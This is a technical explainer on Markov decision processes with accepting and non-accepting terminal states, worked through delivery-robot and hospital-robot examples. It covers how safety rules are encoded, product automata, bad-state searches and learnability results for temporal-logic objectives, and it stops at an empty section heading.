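# Markov decision processes with accepting and non-accepting terminal states, and their use in encoding safety violations

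## The two kinds of terminal state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. At every step, the process is in some state, a decision-maker chooses an action, and the process moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model comes from operations research of the 1950s. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error how to act in an MDP whose probabilities it does not know. Probabilistic model checkers compute how likely a known MDP is to behave in a given way, and planners search a known MDP for a way to reach a goal.

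An MDP can have accepting terminal states for runs that complete the task and non-accepting terminal states for runs that break a safety rule. For example, a delivery robot's episode ends in an accepting state if it hands over its parcel and in a non-accepting state if it slides off the road. Some runs never reach either kind of state, and neighbouring fields use the same terms for different sets of states.

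### The model and a delivery example

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, s0, A, P, R). S is a finite set of states, s0 is the initial state, and A is a finite set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R assigns a reward to each transition. Every state has at least one available action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) omits the rewards, which are not needed for questions about safety alone.

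The delivery robot example is an MDP with five states. The robot starts at a depot, s0, and can take a short icy road, take a long road, or wait.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s0, the depot | short | g with probability 0.9, b with 0.1 |
| s0 | wait | s0 |
| s0 | long | s1 |
| s1, partway along the long road | careful | g with probability 0.98, b with 0.02 |
| s1 | back | s0 |
| b, the slide | any | c |
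| g, parcel delivered | any | g |
| c, the crash | any | c |

A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions. Tappler and colleagues work with memoryless deterministic policies, which fix one action per state. Heck and colleagues allow more general policies, which map the whole path so far to a probability distribution over actions. "Always take the short road" is memoryless and deterministic. "Wait twice, then take the short road" needs memory, because the robot is in s0 at all three decisions and must act differently at the last one. Tossing a coin at the depot needs randomness but no memory. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process driven by chance alone.

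A run is one execution of a policy. Its trace records the initial state, then each action, reward and next state in order. One trace of the robot, leaving out rewards, is s0, long, s1, careful, g. If the policy picks "long" and then "careful", this trace has probability 1 × 0.98 = 0.98.

### Terminal states

An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves, so P(s, a, s) = 1 for every available action a. The states g and c are absorbing. The depot is not, even though "wait" leads back to it, because "short" and "long" lead elsewhere. A robot that waits forever stays at the depot because of its policy and could leave under a different one.

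A terminal state marks the end of the task, and papers define it in two ways. In Tappler and colleagues' definition, the trace stops when it enters a terminal state. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls a state terminal if every enabled action returns to it with probability 1, which makes "terminal" and "absorbing" synonyms. Stopping and looping give the same probability of ever reaching a given state, but they give the same total reward only if the loop has zero reward. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, build this condition into their goal states, where the process stays with probability 1 and at cost 0. The delivery example follows that convention at both g and c.

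Tappler and colleagues then split the terminal states into goal states, where the agent has accomplished its task, and unsafe states. A safety violation occurs whenever a run enters an unsafe state. Goal states are the accepting terminal states and unsafe states are the non-accepting ones, so in the robot example g is accepting and c is non-accepting. This scheme can encode a rule such as "never crash" directly, but a rule about the order of events needs some memory in the state, which an automaton can supply.

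Because both kinds of terminal state are absorbing, no run can both crash and deliver. If the robot could crash on the way home and the designer cares about that, the delivery state g must not be terminal, and the model has to continue until the robot is back.

A run can continue after a violation. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) defines a policy's safety as the probability that a run does not visit the unsafe set before it reaches a terminal state. An extra variable in the state drops to zero at the first unsafe visit and stays there, so the violation is permanent. This encoding suits tasks where the agent can break a rule and still finish, for example by driving across a flower bed.

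### Bad states and boundary states

The slide b is not terminal, and a robot in b has not yet broken a rule, but every action from b leads to c. Tappler and colleagues call a state like b bad, meaning that a run from it reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 under every policy. The crash state c meets this definition trivially.

Heck and colleagues define V_min(s) as the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever entering the states to avoid when the run starts in s. In a finite MDP, a state is bad exactly when V_min(s) = 1, which makes the definition easy to check. For the robot, V_min(b) = 1. Both V_min(s0) and V_min(s1) are 0, because the robot can wait at the depot forever, and from s1 it can return to the depot and wait there.

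A boundary state is not bad itself but has an action that can lead to a bad state. The depot is a boundary state because of the action "short", and s1 is one because of "careful". The agent's choice in both states still affects safety, so Tappler and colleagues build their safety tests around boundary states.

Checking only one step ahead does not always remove the need to identify bad states. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, call an action safe in a state if it has zero probability of leading into the forbidden set. If c is the only forbidden state, "short" passes this check at the depot because it leads to g or b, and neither is forbidden. But in b every action fails the check, so the robot has no safe action left. The one-step check works here only if the modeller finds b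 beforehand and adds it to the forbidden set.

The definition of a bad state is also brittle. If braking in b brought the robot safely to g 1% of the time, b would no longer be bad, since one policy would have a chance of avoiding a violation. It would become a boundary state, because it can lead directly to c, while the depot and s1 would stop being boundary states, having no bad successor. Three states would be reclassified although the danger had barely changed. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by fixing a tolerance ε and collecting the states whose lowest violation probability is below ε. The lowest violation probability in b would be 0.99, so b would stay outside that set for any tolerance a designer would accept.

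### Three outcomes

Every run of the robot does exactly one of three things. It reaches an accepting terminal state, it reaches a non-accepting one, or it goes on forever without reaching either. No run can do two of them, because the two sets of terminal states are disjoint and absorbing. For any policy, therefore,

Pr(accepted) + Pr(violated) + Pr(never terminated) = 1.

The middle term is the violation probability. It is not discounted, so a crash at step 1,000 counts as much as a crash at step 2.

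| Policy from s0 | Accepted | Violated | Never terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| long, then careful | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| wait forever | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The short road violates with probability 0.1 because the robot slides with probability 0.1 and a slide always leads to the crash. Waiting a few times first doesn't change any of the figures in that row. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two roads, and drives carefully on the long one, gets the averages, 0.94 and 0.06. A robot can also go on forever without waiting. A policy that picks "long" at the depot and "back" in s1 keeps it moving forever and gives the same three numbers as standing still.

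The last row of the table shows that a policy can avoid violations without completing the task. Heck and colleagues state a safety specification as an upper limit ν, the safety threshold, on the violation probability. With ν = 0.05, the short road fails and the careful long road passes. Waiting forever also passes, with a lower violation probability than any policy that ever delivers. A reach-avoid specification requires arrival as well. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) requires the system to reach its target set without entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p. With p = 0.95, only the careful long road qualifies among the three policies in the table. An acceptance probability of at least p implies a violation probability of at most 1 − p, but no limit on violations, however strict, guarantees that the system ever delivers.

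Many papers report a single number that combines two of the table's three outcomes, and they differ in which two they combine. Goodall and Belardinelli define the safety probability as 1 minus the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This combines acceptance and non-termination, so a robot that waits forever scores 1. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) instead combines violation and non-termination. It defines the time at which a run hits its target as infinite if the run leaves the safe set first or if it stays safe but never arrives, so a robot that always crashes and one that waits forever both score 0.

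Mazumdar and colleagues rule out the third outcome by assuming that under any policy the process reaches a goal state or a forbidden state within some fixed number of steps, and that the designer knows an upper bound on that number. The probabilities of violation and acceptance then sum to 1, so either one determines the other. The delivery example breaks this assumption twice, through "wait" and the loop between "long" and "back".

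A deadline is the more common remedy. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) fixes a time horizon T and considers the probability that the system reaches the target within that time without first entering the avoid set. Every run then has a definite result at T, but "not finished by T" replaces "never terminated" and also covers robots that were merely slow. The same paper notes that a requirement to stay safe up to T fits the reach-avoid form too, if the designer uses the safe set as the target and checks for arrival only at time T. Waiting at the depot then counts as full success. Tests of trained agents must have a deadline. In the tests by Tappler and colleagues, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps and passes if it has entered no unsafe state, whether or not it has finished the task.

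### Failures that harm nobody

Suppose the robot's battery runs out on the long road. The run ends without the parcel arriving, but nobody gets hurt. The new state e is absorbing and non-accepting, and a modeller with only two labels will probably give it the same label as the crash.

Suppose "long" leads to e with probability 0.1 and to s1 with probability 0.9. The policy "long, then careful" then delivers with probability 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, crashes with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and runs out of battery with probability 0.1. If e counts as a violation, the long road has a violation probability of 0.118 against 0.1 for the short one, so a safety check would select the short, icy road even though it causes more than five times as many crashes. If an empty battery should not count as a violation, it needs its own class, and the sum of outcome probabilities then has four terms.

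Planning research has met both sides of this. Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is 0. Their examples include an aeroplane that crashes in a storm and a traveller who misses a connecting flight and, with it, a concert. Both are dead ends, although the traveller has lost only the price of a ticket. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, start from tasks that have goals, fail states and a further group of terminal states that are neither. A policy counts as safe if it keeps out of the fail states, whether it does so by stopping in a terminal state or by cycling forever. In such a task the empty battery belongs to the further group. (The battery state was only for this comparison; the delivery example keeps its five states.)

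### Names in other fields

The two kinds of terminal state go by different names depending on who is writing.

| Field | Task completed | Rule broken | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | goal state | unsafe state | some authors let the run continue after a violation |
| Planning | goal | dead end | a dead end may be harmless |
| Automata | accepting sink | rejecting sink | the automaton may accept violations |
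| Control | reach set or target set | avoid set or unsafe set | a run may have a deadline |

In the automata row, a sink is an automaton state that a run never leaves after entering it. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the simplest form of the two-ending pattern, in which an agent acts until it reaches either an accepting or a rejecting automaton. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), the counterpart of the rejecting sink is a "non-accepting sink component", a group of mutually reachable automaton states.

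A rejecting sink can represent something other than a safety violation. *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (2022) describes automaton states as "absorbing and non-accepting" when the run can no longer satisfy its specification. If the specification is to deliver a parcel, a flat battery leads to such a state, just as a crash does. In *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025), a rejecting sink marks a sequence of events that cannot occur in the environment.

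Papers also differ in how they use everyday words. Heck and colleagues call the states to avoid "bad states", so in the delivery example the crash would be their bad state. Tappler and colleagues would also count the slide. Schmalz and Jain call a state "unsafe" if no policy can guarantee that the run avoids the fail states. If the robot could not choose "wait" or "back", the depot would be unsafe in this sense, because every remaining policy carries some risk of a crash. It would still be far from bad in the sense of Tappler and colleagues, because the careful long road crashes only twice in a hundred runs. "Target set" means the goal in the control papers, but the 2020 paper on probabilistic reachability and safety uses it for the set of unsafe states.

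"Accepting" can have the opposite meaning. Goodall and Belardinelli track a safety rule with an automaton that accepts exactly those finite sequences of events that have already broken the rule. They therefore label its accepting states "unsafe", and a run that reaches one has ended in what this report calls a non-accepting terminal state.

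## Turning a safety rule into terminal states

In the delivery example, reaching the crash state c breaks the rule "never crash" whatever path the robot took. Other rules depend on the past. Suppose a hospital robot must disinfect its wheels before it enters a ward. Its position in the ward is not enough to tell whether it broke the rule, because that depends on whether it visited the disinfection station first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar pair of rules. Whether a water tank holds at least 1 litre depends only on the current level, but whether a valve has stayed open for at least three seconds depends on when it opened.

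The usual solution is to store the relevant part of the past in the state. A finite automaton, which moves between a few states as events occur, can record whether the robot has disinfected. Pairing the automaton's state with the robot's room gives a product MDP, in which the current state again shows whether the robot has broken the rule.

### Rules that a finite run can settle

Most papers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite sequences of events. Its main operators are X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). "Never crash" becomes G ¬crash, where ¬ means "not", and "eventually deliver" becomes F deliver.

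A terminal state marks a run as accepted or rejected after finitely many steps, so those steps must be enough to decide whether the run satisfies the rule. According to *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024), Kupferman and Vardi defined two kinds of finite beginning that are enough, bad prefixes and good prefixes, in 2001. Every continuation of a bad prefix breaks the rule, and every continuation of a good prefix satisfies it. A rule is a safety rule if every infinite run that breaks it has a bad prefix, and it is co-safe if every infinite run that satisfies it has a good prefix.

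Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, explain why "always" and "eventually" differ here. A run that breaks G ¬crash includes a step at which the robot crashes, and nothing afterwards can undo that. A run that never delivers breaks F deliver, but at every step the robot could still deliver later, so the run has no bad prefix. Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, use a quick test on the formula itself. The modeller first rewrites the formula so that negation applies only to basic events. The rule is safe if its only temporal operators are then X and G, and co-safe if they are X, F and U.

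The verdict on a run stays open until a good or bad prefix occurs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that read a run and output "true", "false" or "?" after each step. The first two outputs are permanent, because any extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, and likewise for good prefixes. A monitor state with output "true" or "false" is therefore always a trap, as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) notes. This justifies making terminal states absorbing, since the run ends only once its verdict can no longer change. The accepting automaton states in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) are absorbing for the same reason.

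Some co-safe rules need both accepting and non-accepting terminal states. One is "p until q", an example from the 2024 paper on finite observations. After any number of steps with p alone, the verdict is still open. A step with q then makes the prefix good, and a step with neither makes it bad, so a run can violate this rule in finite time even though the rule is co-safe. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) claims that safety rules can only produce violations and co-safe rules only successes, which is true of G ¬crash and F deliver but not of "p until q".

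### Building the product for the ward robot

The hospital robot moves between 20 rooms. It must disinfect before it enters the ward and then deliver a sample there.

The modeller first labels the rooms with the events that matter. Room 4 holds the disinfection station and gets the label "disinfect". Rooms 17 to 20 get the label "ward", and room 20, where the robot hands over the sample, also gets "deliver". The other rooms have no label. The rule is then

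(¬ward U disinfect) ∧ F deliver,

where ∧ means "and". The first half forbids the ward until the robot has disinfected. Since room 20 lies in the ward, the robot can't satisfy both halves by delivering first and disinfecting afterwards.

The next step is to translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, one with exactly one next state for each state and label. Software can do this, but the rule is small enough to translate by hand:

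| Automaton state | Label of the room entered | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| dirty | disinfect | clean |
| dirty | ward, with or without deliver | reject |
| dirty | no label | dirty |
| clean | deliver | accept |
| clean | anything without deliver | clean |
| accept | anything | accept |
| reject | anything | reject |

"Dirty" and "clean" are the live states, in which the outcome is still undecided. Only "reject" represents a violation. "Dirty" is also non-accepting, because the robot hasn't finished, but it can still lead to "accept". One reliable way to find the rejecting states of a co-safe automaton is to search backwards from the accepting states and mark as rejecting every state that the search doesn't reach. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) defines a "rejecting sink component" as a largest possible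 group of mutually reachable states that contains no accepting state. Its listed conditions don't include the requirement, implied by the word "sink", that no transition leaves the group. Without that requirement, "dirty" would count as a violation from the start.

Automata for pure safety rules follow a different convention, in which a robot has to stay in accepting states instead of reaching one. Faruq and colleagues build them to accept every finite run that is not a bad prefix. The accepting states are not terminal; if they were, the task would end at the first step.

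The product MDP pairs each room s with each automaton state q. If δ is the automaton's transition function and L(s′) the label of room s′, then

P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose room 2 is a corridor. From there, the action "go to the station" takes the robot to room 4 with probability 0.97. With probability 0.03, the robot misjudges the turning and enters ward room 17. From (2, dirty), this action leads to (4, clean) with probability 0.97 and to a rejecting state with probability 0.03. From (2, clean), the same mistake leads to (17, clean), which is harmless.

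There are 20 × 4 = 80 pairs. The last step merges the 20 pairs that contain "reject" into one non-accepting terminal state and the 20 that contain "accept" into one accepting terminal state, which leaves 20 × 2 + 2 = 42 states. At least six of these never occur. The robot can't be dirty in the station or in any ward room, because entering one of these rooms changes the automaton state, and it can't be in room 20 with the sample undelivered. Software that generates only reachable states will therefore report at most 36.

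Here are two runs of the robot, starting in room 1:

| Step | Accepted run: room | Automaton state | Rejected run: room | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | dirty | 1 | dirty |
| 1 | 2 | dirty | 2 | dirty |
| 2 | 4 | clean | 17 | reject |
| 3 | 2 | clean | – | reject |
| 4 | 17 | clean | – | reject |
| 5 | 20 | accept | – | reject |

Both runs contain the move from room 2 to room 17, but only the second breaks the rule there. A later trip to the station would not undo the violation.

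The five-state delivery example already has this form. Its rule is ¬crash U deliver, whose automaton has one live state. The depot, the long road and the slide are the live product states, and g and c are the terminal ones.

### Why the probabilities come out right

The automaton adds no randomness or choices. Each path through the rooms corresponds to exactly one path through the product, with the same probability, so the probability of a bad prefix in the original MDP equals the probability of reaching the non-accepting terminal state in the product. Merging the "reject" pairs into one state leaves this probability unchanged, because every action from a "reject" pair leads to another "reject" pair. However, merging discards the robot's location at the time of the violation. A modeller who needs to know which ward the robot contaminated can keep one non-accepting state per ward.

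The probability that the robot satisfies the whole ward rule is the probability of reaching "accept". If the modeller drops the delivery requirement and keeps only "no ward before disinfecting", the probability of satisfying the rule is 1 minus the probability of reaching "reject", because a robot that circles the corridors forever also satisfies it.

The product also simplifies policies. Faruq and colleagues point out that a memoryless policy in the product corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original MDP, with one mode for each automaton state. When the ward robot is in room 2, it needs only one bit of memory, dirty or clean, to decide whether to turn towards the station or the ward.

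An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can't build the product in advance. Omi and colleagues instead run the automaton alongside the environment and update q after every step, so the agent observes the pair (s, q) without storing the whole product. Their version also allows for uncertain labels. If a camera identifies a room as a ward with probability 0.9, the automaton updates q using whichever label the agent observes. A wrong label then produces a wrong verdict, and because the verdict is absorbing, later correct readings can't change it.

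Authors differ on when the automaton reads a label. Omi and colleagues use the label of the state the agent enters, as in the formula above. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses the label of the state the agent leaves, so a violation shows up one step late. The delay makes no difference in runs that continue forever, but in a run that stops at a fixed step, the automaton would miss a violation on the last move. Reading on entry misses the label of the starting room, but the modeller can feed that label to the automaton before the first move.

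### What the construction costs and what it leaves out

In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the safety formula, according to Alechina and Logan. *Composition of Nondeterministic and Stochastic Services for LTLf Task Specifications* (2023) also gives a doubly exponential upper bound on the time needed to translate LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite runs, into a deterministic automaton. Rules that people write by hand usually produce much smaller automata. Hahn and colleagues tested their method on 21 small models, and 20 of the automata had nine states or fewer.

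Each additional rule multiplies the number of states. Faruq and colleagues give every task and the safety rule its own automaton, so a product state contains the robot's position and one state from each automaton. Three rules with two live states each would give the hospital robot 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 live states, but keeping the automata separate lets the designer see which rule a run has broken.

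Taking the product of the MDP and the automaton lets the designer reuse any method that only avoids states. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) treats only rules of the form "stay out of the unsafe states" and relies on the product to reduce all other LTL safety rules to that case. Shields, which block dangerous actions, usually start from the same automaton.

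A run can reach a bad state before it produces a bad prefix. The automaton contains no information about the building, so it rejects only once the robot has broken the rule. Suppose the only exit from room 9 is a one-way door into the ward. A dirty robot in room 9 will certainly break the rule, but the automaton still shows "dirty" and has not rejected. The pair (9, dirty) is a bad state in the sense of the previous section, like the slide b. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anyone could detect a fall. Finding such states requires a computation on the whole product.

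Knowledge of the environment can also show early that a rule will never be broken. In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while and then produces either one event r or one error e, after which it idles forever. No finite run could prove "e never occurs" by logic alone, but a monitor with a model of the system can output "true" as soon as it observes r. Similarly, reaching the delivery state g guarantees that the robot satisfies "never crash", because it can't leave g.

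### Rules that no finite run can settle

A patrol robot may be required to visit its charger infinitely often, written G F charger. Whatever it has done so far, it could keep visiting the charger or never visit it again, so no prefix is good or bad. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) shows the same for the rule that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. Any finite run breaks the rule if endless requests follow it and satisfies the rule if endless acknowledgements do, so a monitor would output "?" forever.

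The designer can often replace such a rule with a stricter one. For example, "never go more than 50 steps without charging" is a safety rule, and the 51st step without charging violates it. But someone has to choose the limit, and a limit that is too small can make the rule impossible to follow.

Hahn and colleagues keep the original rule and still use terminal states. They translate the rule into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that takes certain transitions, called accepting transitions, infinitely often. For the charger rule, these are the transitions that record a visit. Some rules need a Büchi automaton with limited nondeterminism, meaning that it sometimes allows more than one transition. For these rules, they use a type of automaton that lets a policy pick the transition without seeing the future. They then form the product and add a new absorbing state t. Whenever the run takes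 an accepting transition, it jumps to t with probability 1 − ζ and continues with probability ζ, where ζ is a number slightly below 1.

A robot that visits the charger forever gets through k visits without jumping to t with probability ζ^k. This tends to 0 as k grows, so the robot reaches t with probability 1. A robot that eventually stops visiting may still have jumped to t during its earlier visits. If it charges exactly ten times, it reaches t with probability 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65 when ζ = 0.9, and about 0.10 when ζ = 0.99. The probability of reaching t is therefore never lower than the probability of satisfying the rule. For a fixed policy without memory in the product, it is higher by at most (1 − ζ) × f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the set of states where it will stay forever.

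This bound leads to their main theorem, which is that there is a threshold ζ′ below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the probability of satisfying the rule. The overestimate only has to be smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. An agent in an unknown environment knows neither the overestimate nor the gap, so it can't compute the threshold. If some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

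The value of ζ matters more in practice. One of their test models has two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions along the way but ends in a loop without any. The second has accepting transitions only in its final loop, so it is the only one that satisfies the rule. With ζ close to 0, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, rated the two chains as equally good after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, and the resulting policy satisfied the rule with probability 0.5. With larger values of ζ it chose the second chain, but its estimate for the first reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

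At that setting, a run takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it jumps to t. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) identify this as the method's drawback, because rewards arrive very late and learning needs long episodes. They propose a different reward scheme to provide rewards earlier.

An MDP can contain both the added state t and an ordinary non-accepting state. One example in the 2018 paper combines "never enter a blue cell" with "visit green cells again and again". Entering blue leads to a trap, and the authors merge all product states that contain it. The example also shows why rewarding the agent for every accepting transition fails. The policy with the highest average reward may accept some risk of entering blue and visit green more often, while another policy visits green less often but is certain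 to satisfy the rule. Reaching t counts only once, so extra visits to green add no reward.

### Which rules an agent can learn with guarantees

Turning a rule into a reachability question makes the best policy easy to compute when the transition probabilities are known, but not necessarily easy to learn when they are unknown. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a "probably approximately correct" guarantee is possible in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Under this guarantee, for any ε and δ, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that an LTL rule allows this in every environment if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether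 the rule is satisfied.

Even the two simplest rules, the co-safe rule "eventually reach h" and the safety rule "never reach q", have no fixed horizon. The terminal-state encoding expresses exactly these two rules, with h as an accepting terminal state and q as a non-accepting one.

The proof uses two nearly identical MDPs. In the first, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to h with probability p, the other leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in the starting state. The second MDP swaps the actions. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess which MDP it is in, and the chance of leaving in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. Keeping the chance of a wrong guess to at most δ therefore takes at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million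 if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p. In experiments, existing algorithms also needed more samples as p fell.

Such a tiny probability matters because the agent repeats its choice until it leaves, and with unlimited time it is certain to take even an exit that has a one-in-a-million chance at each step. Under a deadline of H steps, the chance of leaving through that exit is at most H × p, so an agent that overlooks it loses little. The result therefore does not apply to finitary rules such as "a holds for 100 steps".

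Yang and colleagues list other workarounds. An algorithm can report the best ε it managed, though this may be 1, which is worthless. A designer who knows the smallest transition probability in the environment can rule out the worst cases. Relaxed versions of LTL may also be learnable, though they only conjecture this for one family. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) takes an approach close to the second. It obtains a guarantee for all LTL rules, including the charger rule, but the number of samples also depends on a "recurrence time", roughly how long a finite run must be to resemble the long-term behaviour of an infinite one. This time can be arbitrarily long even in an MDP with very few states, so the two results are compatible.

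### When a violation should not end the run

An absorbing violation state suits harm that is final, or a specification that concerns only whether harm ever occurs. But if the real robot keeps operating after contaminating one ward, the model does not penalize further contamination, and the computed policy gives no guidance on how the robot should behave next.

If people can repair the harm, the automaton can include the repair. Suppose a dirty robot that enters the ward can remedy the contamination by alerting a cleaner within ten steps. The automaton gets a new live condition, "contaminated", with a timer that runs from 10 down to 1. An alert ends this condition, and "reject" now means that the robot failed to report. The ten timer values plus "dirty" and "clean" make 12 live automaton states, which gives 20 × 12 + 2 = 242 product states.

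Some harm is a matter of degree, and a task may be impossible without a little of it. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024), in *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, consider a waste truck that should avoid residential areas when it carries hazardous waste. A "minimum-violation" path reaches the goal while entering as few unwanted regions as possible. A "prioritized safety" path completely avoids certain regions, perhaps residential areas, and then enters as few other unwanted regions, perhaps commercial areas, as possible. Making every unwanted region an absorbing violation could leave the truck with no acceptable route.

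They express the grades through penalties, each η times as large as the one below it. With a penalty of 0.1 for an ordinary step and η = 50, the penalty is 5 for a step in an unwanted region and 250 for a step in a region of the worst kind. The truck will then take a detour of up to about 50 steps to avoid one step in an unwanted region. Their proofs assume that each action has only one possible outcome, and require η to be at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour that could be necessary, which a learning agent has to estimate.

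### Counters and deadlines

A rule that limits repeated harm needs a counter. For example, the hospital robot might be allowed to bump into furniture at most three times. The automaton stores the number of bumps so far (0, 1, 2 or 3) and moves to "reject" at the fourth, which ends the run. This is a safety rule because a run with four bumps is a bad prefix. Combining this automaton with the ward task gives 20 × 2 × 4 + 2 = 162 states.

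The 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues has a benchmark of this type, in which an agent must collect three types of coupon and may incur at most one of two types of penalty. Its automaton has 25 states, the most of any in their tests. A hand count gives the same number: eight possible sets of coupons times three penalty records (none, the first type or the second type), plus one trap state.

The modeller has to decide what counts as one violation. In Leahy and colleagues' setting, the environment emits a label only when the label changes, so a truck that crosses two neighbouring residential cells commits one violation, whereas a counter that increases at every step would record two.

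When harms differ in severity, the counter can add up their costs. If a scratch costs 1 and a dent 5, a budget of 10 requires counter values from 0 to 10 and a violation state for any total above 10. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues review several methods that include the accumulated safety cost in the state. If costs can take any real value, the state space becomes infinite unless the designer rounds them.

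A limit on the average across runs is a different rule from a limit on each run, and it needs no counter. If a robot bumps into furniture 100 times in 1% of its runs and not at all in the rest, it averages one bump per run. It satisfies "at most three on average" but breaks "at most three in any run" with probability 0.01.

A deadline adds to the state a counter that decreases at every step. If the ward robot has 30 steps, the state becomes (room, automaton state, steps left), and there are 20 × 2 × 30 = 1,200 live states. A run that reaches the deadline without finishing needs a separate terminal state, "late", unless lateness counts as a violation. The deadline also means the rule only has to be checked over finite runs. The best action may depend on how many steps are left, since a robot with only two left may have to choose a faster and riskier route.

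Timers that reset need fewer states. In the water tank example, the automaton only has to track which of two positions the valve is in and whether it has been there for one, two or at least three seconds. Six live states are enough for a run of any length.

A deadline can also hide violations. In the delivery example, the policy "long, then careful" takes two steps. With probability 0.02, the robot is then in the slide state b, and it crashes at the third step. Under a two-step deadline, this policy delivers with probability 0.98, violates with probability 0 and is late with probability 0.02. Under a three-step deadline, the same 0.02 counts as a violation. The designer can prevent this error by counting every run that is in a bad state at the deadline as a violation.

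## Computing the chances of completion and violation

A search of the transition graph finds the bad states, such as a dirty hospital robot being in room 9. Solving a system of equations then gives the probabilities of violation and completion for the other states.

### Finding bad states from the graph

The search only needs to know which transitions are possible, so it can run before anyone has estimated a probability. It makes two passes.

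The first pass finds the set Z of states from which some policy avoids a violation with certainty. It starts with all states except the non-accepting terminal ones. Each round removes any state in which every action could lead out of the current set, and the pass ends when a round removes nothing. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) gives this procedure for stochastic games, which are MDPs with an opponent who also chooses moves, and notes that it takes at most as many rounds as there are states.

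For the delivery robot, the first round removes the slide b, because every action there leads to the crash c. The depot s0 stays because the robot can wait there, s1 because it can go back, and g because it never leaves. The second round removes nothing, so Z contains s0, s1 and g.

The second pass searches backwards from Z. If a state has a path into Z, a policy that follows the path has some chance of reaching Z and staying safe from then on, so the state is not bad. All other states are bad, and here these are b and c.

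The first pass alone would remove too many states. In the variant where braking in b saves the robot 1% of the time, this pass still removes b, because braking could also end in c. The second pass finds the path from b to g and leaves c as the only bad state.

A single backward search from g is enough to find the dead ends, which are the states from which the robot can't complete the task. Every state that the search doesn't reach is a dead end. The dead ends include all the bad states and some harmless ones. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) finds dead ends numerically instead. It assigns a cost of −1 to the step into the goal and 0 to all other steps, so the dead ends are the states where the lowest achievable total is 0. It also defines an "attention state" as one from which at least one policy has no chance of reaching the goal. The depot is an attention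 state, because the robot can wait there forever.

The search ignores the size of the probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether the short road causes a slide in 10% of runs or in 0.001%. It also has no rounding errors. But a single missing or spurious transition in the model can change the result, as the braking example shows.

### The two sets of equations

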